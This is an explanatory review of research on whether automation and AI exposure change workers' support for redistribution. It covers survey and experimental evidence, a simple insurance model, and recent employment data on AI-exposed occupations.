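# How Automation and AI Job Threats Change Public Support for Redistribution

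## The question, the argument behind it, and how it is tested

Political economists study what happens to people's politics when machines can do their work, and above all whether those who stand to lose ask for more redistribution, meaning taxes and transfers that move income from richer to poorer people. The older studies are mostly about industrial robots and office computers, while newer ones are about artificial intelligence (AI), which can also do skilled work that earlier machines mostly could not.

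By November 2026, US insurance employment had fallen for 13 months in a row, according to Glassdoor economist Daniel Zhao, who did not attribute the fall to AI (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026). A claims clerk in that industry who reads that AI may soon take over claims handling could respond in several ways. She could ask for compensation, which here means income support for people who lose from technological change, such as higher unemployment benefits, wage insurance (which tops up the pay of someone who has to take a worse job) or a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, without a work requirement or means test). She could want the state to pay for retraining. She could favour restriction, meaning policy that slows, limits or taxes the use of labour-replacing technology. She might want tariffs or fewer immigrants, though neither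 would stop insurers from automating claims handling. She might also vote for a populist party, stop voting, or change nothing.

Support for unemployment benefits is different from support for redistribution in general. Unemployment benefits are social insurance, meaning public payments triggered by a loss. A well-paid clerk may want them because she fears losing her job, even if she would pay more into a general redistribution programme than she got back. So threatened workers who support unemployment benefits don't necessarily want higher taxes on the rich.

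### The compensation argument

The expectation that automation will create a demand for transfers, and that governments will meet it, rests on a chain of claims. Call it the compensation argument. It has six premises:

1. Automation raises the risk that some workers lose their jobs or part of their pay.
2. Those workers perceive the risk.
3. Perceived risk makes them want transfers.
4. They blame technology for the threat.
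5. They vote on it.
6. Parties deliver what these voters want.

Gallego and Kurer (2022), in their review *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, describe the standard theory as a "classical political economy" model in which labour market risk shapes a person's economic interest, and that interest shapes political preferences. They judged the evidence that automation risk raises support for redistribution to be mixed. They found a much firmer link between automation and votes for the populist radical right, which the theory does not easily explain. If displacement does material damage, the people it hurts should want more government spending and support left-wing parties. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asks why many of them instead turn to right-wing populists who often oppose wider transfers.

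The argument fails if any premise fails. A clerk who never notices the threat won't demand anything because of it. If she notices but expects to find another job easily, she may see no need for transfers, and if she blames offshoring, she has a reason to prefer a tariff. If she wants better benefits but votes on crime, a party won't win her vote by offering them. Parties also may not take up the demand once it exists. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, less than 1% of speeches were about AI and work. Compensation made up only 2.3% of the policy responses that politicians linked to the subject.

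A premise can also hold for only some people, and these losses compound across the steps. Suppose 70 of every 100 threatened clerks perceive the risk, 70% of those want transfers, 70% of those blame technology, and 70% of those vote on that basis. That leaves about 24 of the original 100, so the electoral pressure is weak even though most of those who reach each step pass it.

The argument is about whether automation itself creates political pressure to compensate workers. Governments could compensate them even if the argument is wrong. A government could raise unemployment benefits because of a recession, or for reasons of its own.

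### Exposure, perceived risk, job loss and salience

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating four different things as one.

Automation exposure is how much of the work in an occupation or region machines can do. Researchers measure it from tasks or robot use, not from what workers believe. For computers, the usual measure is routine task intensity, the share of a job that consists of rule-based steps such as "if X, then Y". AI exposure is the overlap between an occupation's tasks and what AI systems can do, whether AI would replace the worker or make them more productive, which is called complementarity. A high AI exposure score is therefore not a forecast of job loss. The think tank Equitable Growth points out in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* that the score also depends on researchers' assumptions, including how they break jobs into tasks.

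Perceived risk is a person's own estimate of the chance of losing their job to technology. Realised job loss is actually losing a job to technology. Salience is how much a person is thinking about a threat when they form an opinion or vote.

Workers can be exposed to automation without losing their jobs. Gallego and Kurer describe a German study of industries that adopted robots. In that study, existing workers kept their jobs but their wages suffered, and firms hired fewer young people. Law or cost may also stop firms from automating work that machines could do.

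Workers' exposure to AI can also differ from the risk they perceive. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports a representative British survey in which 24% of workers expected to lose from AI and 10% expected to gain. These expectations correlated with expert exposure scores, but education, gender, age and sector also mattered. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, starts from the observation that highly exposed workers tend to anticipate better earnings and prospects. Workers who expect to gain have little reason to demand compensation, however high their exposure score, so higher exposure could predict less support for redistribution rather than more.

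The threat of losing a job may have different political effects from actually losing it. Gallego and Kurer review panel data from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland in which routine workers who still held their threatened jobs were particularly likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed tended not to vote.

Salience is harder to measure. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports an Opinium survey of 1,215 UK workers conducted in April 2026. It found that 54% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment, yet 55% were not very or not at all worried about AI replacing their own job, against 38% who were worried. A threat can evidently be prominent in people's view of the economy while they feel fairly safe themselves. Conversely, the insurance clerk might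 put her own risk at one in three and still not think of it when she votes, because the change is gradual and the candidates have spent the campaign on immigration.

### What AI has done to employment so far

As of late 2026, there is no sign of mass unemployment from AI in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, though Carbonaro also reported an unexpected loss of 6,000 jobs that month.

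The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could automate each task. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

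Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three fifths. That left employment in the exposed group about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and layoffs contribute little. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to complement their work.

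Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their sample, which leans towards big firms, than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. AI seems likely to have caused part of it.

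Most people who answer questions about AI and their jobs have not lost a job to AI, so researchers are mostly measuring reactions to an expected loss. The people AI has most plausibly hurt so far are those whom firms never hired. They cannot point to a job they lost, often do not qualify for unemployment insurance, and do not appear in surveys of employed workers.

### How researchers test the premises

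The simplest design is the cross-sectional survey, in which researchers question many people once and compare, for instance, the views of workers in exposed and less exposed occupations. It can show how common an opinion is and which groups hold it, but it is weak evidence about causes. Clerks and plumbers differ in schooling, pay, sex and union membership as well as in exposure, and Gallego and Kurer note that the field has not agreed on which of these differences to adjust for. When researchers measure perceived risk, causation may also run in reverse, since people who already distrust business may be quicker to believe that AI threatens them.

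In Jacobs's survey of 8,234 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept a lower guaranteed income in exchange for leaving it. The threat of automation may have led them to accept less, but the survey can't establish that it did. As Jacobs points out, pessimistic people might both ask for less and expect automation.

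An information treatment avoids this problem by showing facts or forecasts to a randomly chosen part of the sample. Researchers then compare that group's answers with those of a control group. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a gap in their answers larger than chance would produce is an effect of the information.

Suppose a forecast raises the average perceived chance of job loss from 30% to 40%, and support for higher benefits rises from 50% to 52%. If the forecast worked only through perceived risk, a ten-point increase in perceived risk raised support by two points. With 1,000 people in each group, though, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.4 points either way, so the researchers would report no significant effect even though there could be a small real one. A null result can also occur because respondents already knew the forecast or didn't believe it,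 which is why *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) gives so much attention to measuring beliefs and how far the information changes them. If perceived risk didn't change, the experiment hasn't tested whether it affects policy preferences.

Respondents may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, a problem known as experimenter demand. The World Bank's Development Impact blog lists several remedies: a follow-up survey some time later, a follow-up that a different organisation presents as unrelated, methods that keep answers anonymous, and asking participants what they thought the study was about. A delayed follow-up also shows whether the effect lasts, which matters because an effect that disappears in a few weeks will not decide an election unless campaigns keep renewing it. Most respondents answer within minutes of reading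 the treatment, and some effects of political narratives about AI have faded over time.

In a conjoint experiment, people judge scenarios whose features vary at random. Researchers might describe a layoff, vary its cause (AI, offshoring, falling sales), the firm's profits and the workers' length of service, and ask whether the state should support the workers. By averaging over the other features, they can estimate how much the cause alone matters. This method suits questions about blame and deservingness, because people asked directly may give the answer they think is respectable. But the estimate depends on which features the researchers included, and it describes how people judge a layoff when they are told its cause, which in ordinary life they often have to guess.

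Studies of elections usually need a measure for whole regions, and here the common tool is the shift-share design. Researchers take each region's mix of industries at the start (the shares) and multiply it by the growth of robot use in each industry nationwide (the shifts). Here are two invented regions:

| Industry | New robots per 1,000 workers, nationwide | Share of Northport's jobs | Share of Southvale's jobs |
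|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 20 | 40% | 5% |
| Food processing | 4 | 10% | 25% |
| Everything else | 0 | 50% | 70% |

Northport's exposure is 0.40 × 20 + 0.10 × 4 = 8.4 robots per 1,000 workers, and Southvale's is 0.05 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.0. If the populist vote rises by 5.0 points in Northport and 1.8 in Southvale, the difference of 3.2 points over 6.4 robots per 1,000 workers suggests an effect of half a point for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. A real study would use hundreds of regions and adjust for other differences between them. The calculation doesn't use the number of robots in Northport itself, which helps because local firms might have bought robots for reasons connected with local politics or the local economy.

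According to *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2025), the calculation identifies a cause only if one of two conditions holds. Either the shares are as good as random, so that car-making regions had no other reason to vote differently, or there are many industries and the shifts are as good as random across them. Both conditions are hard to meet in studies of robots. Car-making regions may also have lost work to imports, which could have changed how they voted. Gallego and Kurer report that the car industry has more than 70% of the robots in the standard data, so a study covering dozens of industries may in practice be comparing places that make cars with places that don't. Regional results also don't show whether a change in votes came from threatened workers, their neighbours, or newcomers who replaced people who moved away.

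Another weakness of surveys is that respondents don't bear the consequences of their answers. They can favour a basic income without paying the tax that would fund it, or back a ban on AI in claims handling without paying a higher insurance premium. In a referendum, voters decide on an actual proposal, usually after hearing both sides campaign, and the result can become law. Swiss voters decided on a basic income proposal this way in 2016. But a referendum provides less detail than a survey, because one country votes once on one text. Researchers cannot tell from the count alone which voters feared automation and which disliked the cost, the wording or the people proposing it.

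## Workers' exposure and their support for redistribution

The third premise of the compensation argument is that people who think they may lose their jobs want transfers. Many studies test this by comparing support for redistribution in occupations with high and low exposure scores, without asking workers how they see their own risk. In European data on computers and other older technology, people in high-scoring occupations are slightly more supportive. Two recent European studies that use AI exposure scores mostly find the opposite. These results may be compatible, because people can want transfers for two different reasons.

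### The income motive and the insurance motive

People with an income motive want transfers because they would get back more than they pay. Suppose a government takes 10% of everyone's pay and hands the money back in equal shares. If average pay is $45,000, everyone receives $4,500. A claims clerk on $40,000 pays $4,000 and comes out $500 ahead, while a manager on $90,000 ends up $4,500 worse off. In the standard model of this motive (Meltzer and Richard, 1981), if taxes did no economic damage, everyone below the mean income would favour a 100% tax and everyone above it would favour no tax.

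People with an insurance motive want transfers because they might need them later, whatever they earn now.

Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, expect support for redistribution to fall with income and rise with exposure to automation. They also expect exposure to matter more among better-paid workers, because they have more to lose.

### How much insurance a threatened worker wants

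A small model, simpler than the ones in this literature, shows how the insurance motive works. A worker earns a wage w and loses her job with probability p. Employed people pay a flat tax at rate t, and everyone who loses a job gets the same benefit b. She chooses the tax rate she wants before she knows whether she will keep her job. Her utility is the logarithm of what she has to spend, so losing half her income hurts equally whether she starts rich or poor. Her expected utility is

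(1 − p) ln[(1 − t)w] + p ln b

The tax has to pay for the benefit. If a share q of all workers lose their jobs and the employed earn m on average, then b = t × m(1 − q)/q. She can't influence m or q. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the part of her expected utility that depends on the tax is just

(1 − p) ln(1 − t) + p ln t

This is highest where p/t = (1 − p)/(1 − t), which gives t = p.

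So a worker with a 5% risk wants a 5% tax, and if her risk rises to 15%, she wants a 15% tax. Her wage doesn't affect the tax she wants, so the clerk and the manager want the same tax if they face the same risk.

If everyone's risk rises from 5% to 15%, there are more claimants and fewer taxpayers, so the benefit that the preferred tax can fund falls from 95% to 85% of the average wage. In both cases, the benefit equals an average earner's take-home pay. If only the clerk's risk rises to 15%, the model implies that she would want a 15% tax, which would fund a benefit of 2.85 times the average wage because everyone else's risk is still 5%. No parliament would pass that, and if the law capped benefits at average take-home pay, she would want a 5% tax again. A threat to a large part of the workforce should therefore raise demand for insurance much more than a threat to one small occupation.

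The result depends on several assumptions, including logarithmic utility. If people are more risk-averse than that, better-paid workers want more insurance, because a benefit that is the same for everyone replaces less of their wage. Suppose everyone faces the same risk and has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, compared with 1 under logarithmic utility. An average earner still wants a tax of 5% when the risk is 5% and 15% when it is 15%. Someone on twice the average wage wants 6.9% at the lower risk and 20% at the higher. The increase in risk therefore raises the average earner's preferred tax by 10 percentage points and the richer worker's by about 13, the pattern Thewissen and Rueda expect. If people are less risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, the pattern reverses.

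The model also assumes that job loss lasts for the whole period. If the clerk expects to find similar work a third of the way through, a 15% risk of losing her job counts as only 5%, and her preferred tax falls to 5%. Savings or a partner's wage would lower it further, possibly to zero, and any damage that taxes and benefits do to employment would also lower it. Because p is the risk she perceives, she wants a 5% tax if she believes her risk is 5%, even if it is actually 15%.

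The last assumption is that only people who lose their jobs receive money. If part of the tax also goes to low earners in work, the income motive applies again, and well-paid workers want less redistribution, however threatened they are. The assumption matters because most of the evidence comes from a survey question about income differences in general.

### Routine work and support for redistribution in Europe

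Thewissen and Rueda used European Social Survey answers from 64,639 people in 17 Western European countries between 2002 and 2012. They scored occupations by routine task intensity, and office clerks scored highest and general managers lowest. The scores come from US job descriptions, so a clerk in Portugal gets the same score as one in Norway. The survey asked how far people agreed that the government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels, and about 65% agreed.

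People in more routine occupations supported redistribution more. A one-standard-deviation increase in routine intensity, roughly the difference between a building worker and a machine operator, went with about 0.05 points more support on a five-point scale. When Thewissen and Rueda split the answers into those who agreed and those who didn't, each additional point on the routine index went with a 1.8 percentage point increase in agreement. By that estimate, office clerks are about 7 percentage points more likely to agree than otherwise similar general managers. These two occupations are the furthest apart on the index in the data.

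van Hoorn (2022), in *Automatability of Work and Preferences for Redistribution*, used later rounds of the same survey as well, covering about 173,000 people in up to 32 countries. He measured automation risk differently, by averaging what workers in each occupation had said in a 1997 survey about whether new technologies would create or destroy jobs. His estimate is also positive and also small.

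| Study and unit | Comparison between otherwise similar people | Difference in support for redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Thewissen and Rueda, points on a five-point scale | One standard deviation more routine work | +0.05 |
| | One standard deviation more education | −0.07 |
| | Income 1.5 times the mean instead of half the mean | −0.18 |
| | Union member instead of non-member | +0.18 |
| van Hoorn, standard deviations | One standard deviation more automation risk | +0.05 |
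| | One standard deviation higher income rank | −0.08 |
| | One standard deviation further right politically | −0.18 |

In van Hoorn's estimates, automation risk matters a bit more than half as much as income and about a quarter as much as ideology. That effect isn't trivial, given that occupation scores are a crude measure of any one person's risk. But being left-wing or belonging to a union predicts support for redistribution much better than how routine someone's job is.

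Thewissen and Rueda also found, as expected, that the link between routine work and support for redistribution was stronger at higher incomes. Each additional point on the routine index went with 0.026 points more support among people with half the mean income and 0.059 points more among people with 1.75 times the mean. They found no significant link among the poorest people, those with less than a quarter of the mean. The income motive alone can't easily explain this pattern across incomes, which is good evidence for the insurance motive. They suggest that the pattern could allow a coalition between low-paid workers in non-routine jobs and well-paid workers in routine ones.

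I doubt that such a coalition would be strong.

Moving from half the mean income to 1.75 times the mean lowers support for redistribution by about 0.2 points, and one extra point on the routine index offsets only about 0.03 points of that drop.

### Does exposure cause the difference?

People in routine jobs differ from other people in many ways, and the estimated link between routine work and support for redistribution shrinks as researchers adjust for these differences. Thewissen and Rueda's coefficient on the routine index is 0.085 with no adjustment, 0.067 after adjusting for income, and 0.042 after adding education, sex, age, religiosity, union membership and unemployment. Adjusting for social class as well lowers it to 0.028. Van Hoorn's estimate falls from 0.119 to 0.046 once he includes all his controls. Some of this adjustment probably goes too far, because automation can itself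 lower a worker's income or eliminate her job. Holding income and employment constant therefore removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

Workers also choose their occupations, within limits. Thewissen and Rueda argue that this should weaken the link they find between automation risk and support for redistribution, since cautious people who like public insurance would choose safe jobs. Van Hoorn points out that selection could also exaggerate the link, because people with fewer skills have more trouble getting jobs that are hard to automate and gain more from redistribution whatever happens to technology. Years of schooling measure skill only roughly, so the controls may not remove all of this bias.

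He also tested the insurance motive using data on people's partners. If the motive is real, a threat to a husband's job should affect his wife's views too, because they share the household's income. Among about 70,000 people with partners, one standard deviation more risk in the partner's occupation went with 0.02 standard deviations more support for redistribution, beyond the effect of the person's own occupation. This fits the insurance motive, but people tend to choose partners with similar backgrounds and politics, and even a little of that similarity could explain an effect this small.

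Van Hoorn also calculated that unmeasured factors would wipe out his result if their link to occupation were 0.56 times as strong as that of the measured factors. He concedes that this "gives reason for caution", but argues that the unmeasured factors would have to explain about 10.5% of the variation in support, when ideology explains only 2.7%. That defence seems mistaken, because the 0.56 compares how closely the two sets of factors are tied to occupation and is not a share of variation explained. The ratio also depends on an assumption about how much of the variation in support could be explained in principle, and it ranged from 0.28 to 2.26 under the alternatives he tried.

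When Thewissen and Rueda's sample is split, support for redistribution rises as work becomes more routine among non-routine occupations, but falls slightly among routine ones. The fall is no longer statistically significant without office clerks, who are numerous and have by far the highest routine scores, but support still doesn't rise. This is also awkward for the idea that fear of automation drives the overall result, because support should then keep rising as jobs become more routine.

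The two studies differ on which jobs are at risk. Drivers have the second-lowest score on the routine index but one of the highest in van Hoorn's data. His survey question was about the number of jobs in the country, not in the respondent's own line of work, which may explain some of the difference. An occupation could score high because its members are pessimistic about technology in general. Such different measures give similar estimates, which is somewhat reassuring but could also mean that both are picking up something else about these jobs, such as low status or little control over one's work.

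However, Thewissen and Rueda found that routine work did not predict trust in the police or the legal system, so routine work isn't simply a marker of general discontent. Automation exposure seems more likely than not to have a small causal effect on support for redistribution, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Experiments that change people's perceived risk test this more directly.

### Why AI exposure may reduce support

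In Thewissen and Rueda's data, people whose jobs firms could more easily move abroad supported redistribution less, by about 0.07 points per standard deviation of this exposure. Thewissen and Rueda cite Stefanie Walter's explanation that highly skilled workers in these jobs tend to gain from globalisation. AI could similarly reduce support for redistribution if the workers most exposed to it expect to gain.

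Suppose AI makes the clerk more productive and her pay rises from $40,000 to $48,000, while average pay stays at $45,000. The 10% scheme that used to leave her $500 better off now costs her $300, so her income motive is now a reason to oppose redistribution. The raise doesn't weaken her insurance motive. In the logarithmic model, her wage has no effect on the tax she wants, and if she is more risk-averse than the model assumes, a higher wage makes her want more insurance. Higher pay can explain why she would oppose reducing income differences, but she would want lower unemployment benefits only if she also thought her job had become safer.

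In the August 2025 version of *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Ranjit Lall, a political scientist at Oxford, argues that AI exposure weakens workers' support for redistribution if they expect their wage gains to exceed their losses from being replaced. The July 2026 revision adds that AI must raise income "without commensurately intensifying employment risks". The revised condition is better because a worker who expects both higher pay and a higher chance of dismissal has reasons to support redistribution less and reasons to support it more.

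Lall tested the argument in Western Europe with observational data and an original experiment. He found that people in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The result for the populist right fits his argument because he describes these parties as increasingly favouring welfare spending. But the exposure result comes from comparing occupations, so people in exposed occupations may have leaned this way before AI mattered to them.

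Knotz (2025), in *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, uses several rounds of the European Social Survey to separate exposure (how much of a worker's job AI can do) from complementarity (how much AI can help the worker do it). Among workers with high complementarity, those with more exposure show lower support for redistribution and for right-wing populist parties than those with low exposure. Knotz suggests that people may lose out if they can't take full advantage of AI at work. One possible reading is that workers whom AI could help, but whose jobs include few tasks it can do, see others getting ahead.

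The timing makes it harder to conclude that AI exposure simply caused lower support for redistribution. Knotz's data cover about two decades, and for most of that time few people used anything now called AI at work. If gains from AI had turned exposed workers against redistribution, the link between high exposure and lower support should have grown stronger as the technology spread, but it weakened. The scores may mostly identify skilled office jobs whose holders always supported redistribution less, or workers who once expected to gain may have started to worry. The link between low exposure and higher support did grow stronger, which fits the idea that workers with low exposure increasingly feel left behind.

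Workers had reason to expect to gain from AI in the 2010s, before ChatGPT appeared. *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) found that occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment in 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) found that wage growth in Germany between 2012 and 2019 was 2.3 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure.

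Employers' plans give less reason for optimism about pay. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), firms that revised their beliefs about automation expected to gain financially, but they raised their wage expectations by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.28%. The paper also cites research on chatbots by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that only 3% to 7% of productivity gains reached workers' wages. If hopes of higher pay are reducing exposed workers' support for redistribution, that support could rise if the higher pay doesn't come.

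These hopes may not be the explanation. In the British survey, workers who expected to gain from AI and workers who expected to lose supported redistribution to a similar extent. If expected pay were decisive, those who expected to gain should have supported it less. Jacobs, however, found that workers who felt more threatened by AI wanted more redistribution, whether they valued work for its own sake or worked mainly for the money. He stresses that this is a correlation. Still, it suggests that AI exposure scores and felt threat can have opposite relationships with support for redistribution, so lower support among more exposed workers doesn't rule out that workers who feel threatened want redistribution as insurance.

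Pay and education complicate all of these comparisons. In the United States, Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* reports that exposure is higher among better-paid workers, depending on how they use AI. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, by their own account, but the gap became statistically insignificant after adjustment for education and reversed after further adjustment for occupation and industry. Democrats are also more likely to work in AI-exposed occupations, whereas Lall finds that exposed workers in Western Europe lean towards the mainstream right. AI exposure apparently doesn't push people in the same political direction everywhere, unless other differences between these workers hide its effect.

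The findings also depend on the exposure score. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* uses a score based on patents and finds that exposed workers in 26 European countries are more likely to support the radical right, whereas Lall finds that exposed workers are less likely to support the populist right.

Following the same workers over time would remove many of these problems, because their upbringing and schooling stay fixed while the technology around them changes. It could also show whether AI increases support for redistribution among some exposed workers and reduces it among others. In *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, Inglese (2025) expects AI to create winners and losers among people with similar levels of skill. If he is right, the winners could want less redistribution and the losers more, leaving the average change among exposed workers close to zero even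 though many of them changed their views.

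## Telling people that their jobs are at risk

If the third premise is right, making people think their jobs are at greater risk should increase their support for transfers. In the most direct experimental test so far, support rose modestly. In most other experiments, people changed some of their beliefs about automation but kept their views on policy.

### The risk in one's own occupation

In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work (*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, 2023). Each person first estimated the chance of losing their job, or not finding one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. About 18% saw no risk, while 38% put their risk above 50%.

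A random half of participants then saw the average answer that workers in their occupation had given in a 2020 survey. The screen compared it with their own estimate, in red if the average was higher and in green if it was lower. Half of this group read that the number came from expert economists at Oxford, and the other half that it came from people in similar jobs. The label made no significant difference. Golin and Rauh used the number only to shift beliefs, and don't defend it as a forecast by people who had studied the technology.

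The analysis relies on the gap between the risk people guessed for their job and the figure they were then shown. For example, a claims clerk who guessed 20% and then read 50% got 30 points of bad news, while a colleague who guessed 70% and read the same figure got 20 points of good news. About 55% of those who were shown a figure got bad news.

For each 100 points of bad news, support for redistribution rose by 0.22 standard deviations on an index that combines preferred taxes, unemployment benefits, early retirement and basic income. The preferred average income tax rate rose by 1.9 percentage points. For the clerk, with her 30 points, the increases are 0.07 standard deviations and about half a percentage point of tax. The 95% confidence interval for the index is roughly 0.01 to 0.43, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the estimate.

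Most of the effect came from people who saw a higher number than they had estimated. Those who saw a number at least 50 points above their own estimate scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the index than comparable people who saw no number, and they wanted an income tax rate 4 points higher. Seeing a lower number than they had estimated had no systematic effect on people's index scores.

Golin and Rauh measured the basic income people wanted as the logarithm of the monthly amount plus one, which gives a lot of weight to anyone who moves away from zero. By the usual conversion, people given the worst news wanted a payment more than twice as large. But if one person in ten went from wanting nothing to wanting $1,000 a month, the average logarithm would rise about as much as if everyone doubled their figure.

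The largest effects probably come from the least reliable numbers. The biggest gap was 100 points, which is only possible if an occupation's 2020 average was 100%, presumably because very few of its workers had answered. Across narrow occupations, average fears in the two surveys correlated at only 0.35.

Workers' own plans changed less than their policy views. Bad news didn't make them more likely to plan on retraining or changing occupation, but support for government-funded training rose by close to 10 percentage points among those given the worst news, although this estimate is less certain. The worst news did raise workers' stated likelihood of joining or staying in a union, by 9.3 points. This doesn't quite fit the compensation argument, since a union might negotiate better redundancy pay but might also resist automation.

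Telling people that their jobs were at risk also had no clear effect on which party they intended to vote for. If anything, it made them less likely to vote at all, which is a problem for the fifth premise.

### Changed beliefs, unchanged policy views

Zhang, a political scientist, had already run three experiments on the same question in *No Rage Against the Machines*, which circulated in 2019 and appeared in conference proceedings in 2022. According to Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022), telling people their chances of losing their jobs to automation corrected their views of the threat to American jobs but didn't change their preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade. Nor did it "increase support for policies that will prepare workers for future technological disruptions", Zhang wrote, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines*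 (2019).

In Axios's *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), Zhang said that economic anxiety might not be the main driver of support for Donald Trump. The experiments can't show that, because people may be anxious about rents, imports or medical bills without thinking about robots. Golin and Rauh are also more cautious about the policy result, which they describe as inconclusive.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tried to reassure people instead. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers, 3,066 in the United States and 2,081 in Germany. One group read that digital technology need not reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive. The text cited a study by Graetz and Michaels in which total hours worked held steady as technology use grew. Another group read that more qualified workers had displaced less qualified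 ones. The second text had little effect, probably because about 90% of people already expected automation to affect social groups unequally.

The reassuring text lowered concern about rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations. It had no significant average effect on demand for redistribution, anti-poverty programmes or labour market policy.

The reassuring text moved some people's views in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. Before the experiment, Arntz and colleagues had asked people whether technology would raise or lower the value of human work. After reading the text, optimists wanted less government intervention, people with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists didn't change their policy views. Arntz and colleagues speculate that some people see no point in policy when the problem looks hopeless, so a less frightening picture encourages them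 to ask for help. If that's right, frightening people about AI could be a poor way to build support for compensation.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The experiment's four groups averaged about 1,290 people each, and dividing each group by three kinds of prior belief leaves about 430 per subgroup. Arntz and colleagues say that reliably detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations requires at least 700 people per group.

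The results also make it hard to argue that concern about national unemployment drove demand for policy. Pessimists became less worried about unemployment but wanted the same policies as before, while optimists wanted less intervention even though their concern hadn't changed.

### Fear for other people's jobs and for one's own

More than half of the people in the American and German survey expected digital technology to raise unemployment, but only a little over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about becoming unemployed themselves because of it. Part of this difference arises because the question about people's own jobs covered only five years. It is also reasonable to expect job losses overall and still feel fairly safe. If everyone believed that AI would eliminate one job in ten, the average person would put their own risk at about 10%.

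More importantly, expecting mass unemployment was almost unrelated to fearing for one's own job, with a correlation below 0.1. The two fears also have different sources. In both countries, people who had been unemployed or did routine work were more afraid for their own jobs, though the link with routine work was stronger in the United States. Concern about unemployment in general depended more on politics, at least in the United States, where left-wing respondents were about 0.2 standard deviations more worried than otherwise similar right-wing ones.

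General pessimism has since become a majority view of AI in particular. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Their paper, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), mainly studies political narratives about AI.

In Ladreit's own experiment, 2,977 American adults read a short news story in August and September 2022 about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workers. Some read that machines would take over part of production, while the control group read no explanation for the layoffs. People who read about the machines became more negative about technology's impact on American workers in general, but not about its impact on their own job or career. Their support for retraining and financial help was practically the same as the control group's,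 with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations.

This result is less surprising for two reasons. Close to 75% of the control group already supported each of these policies, which left limited room for an increase. The control group had also read about layoffs, so the experiment only tests whether blaming machines adds anything to the effect of reading about layoffs.

Ladreit concludes that people didn't feel personally threatened and so had little reason to change their policy demands. This fits the insurance motive, which depends on a worker's own chance of losing her job. News about the country would matter to her mainly if it changed that chance or convinced her that she would struggle to find another job.

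But people's fear doesn't have to be about their own jobs to go with support for redistribution. Jacobs found that workers who felt AI threatened the number and quality of jobs in their industry tended to be more supportive of redistribution. Workers may see a threat to their industry as personal in a way that a threat to "American jobs" is not.

### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), in *The Journal of Politics*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people dismiss automation because it seems far away, in which case a nearer date should worry them more. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", capable of replacing workers from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group got no timeline. Participants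 then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on several policies.

Shorter timelines generally didn't increase worry, and they didn't raise support for basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, concern about technological unemployment was higher than in the control group, but policy preferences were no different. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. This is odd, since many participants will have retired by then.

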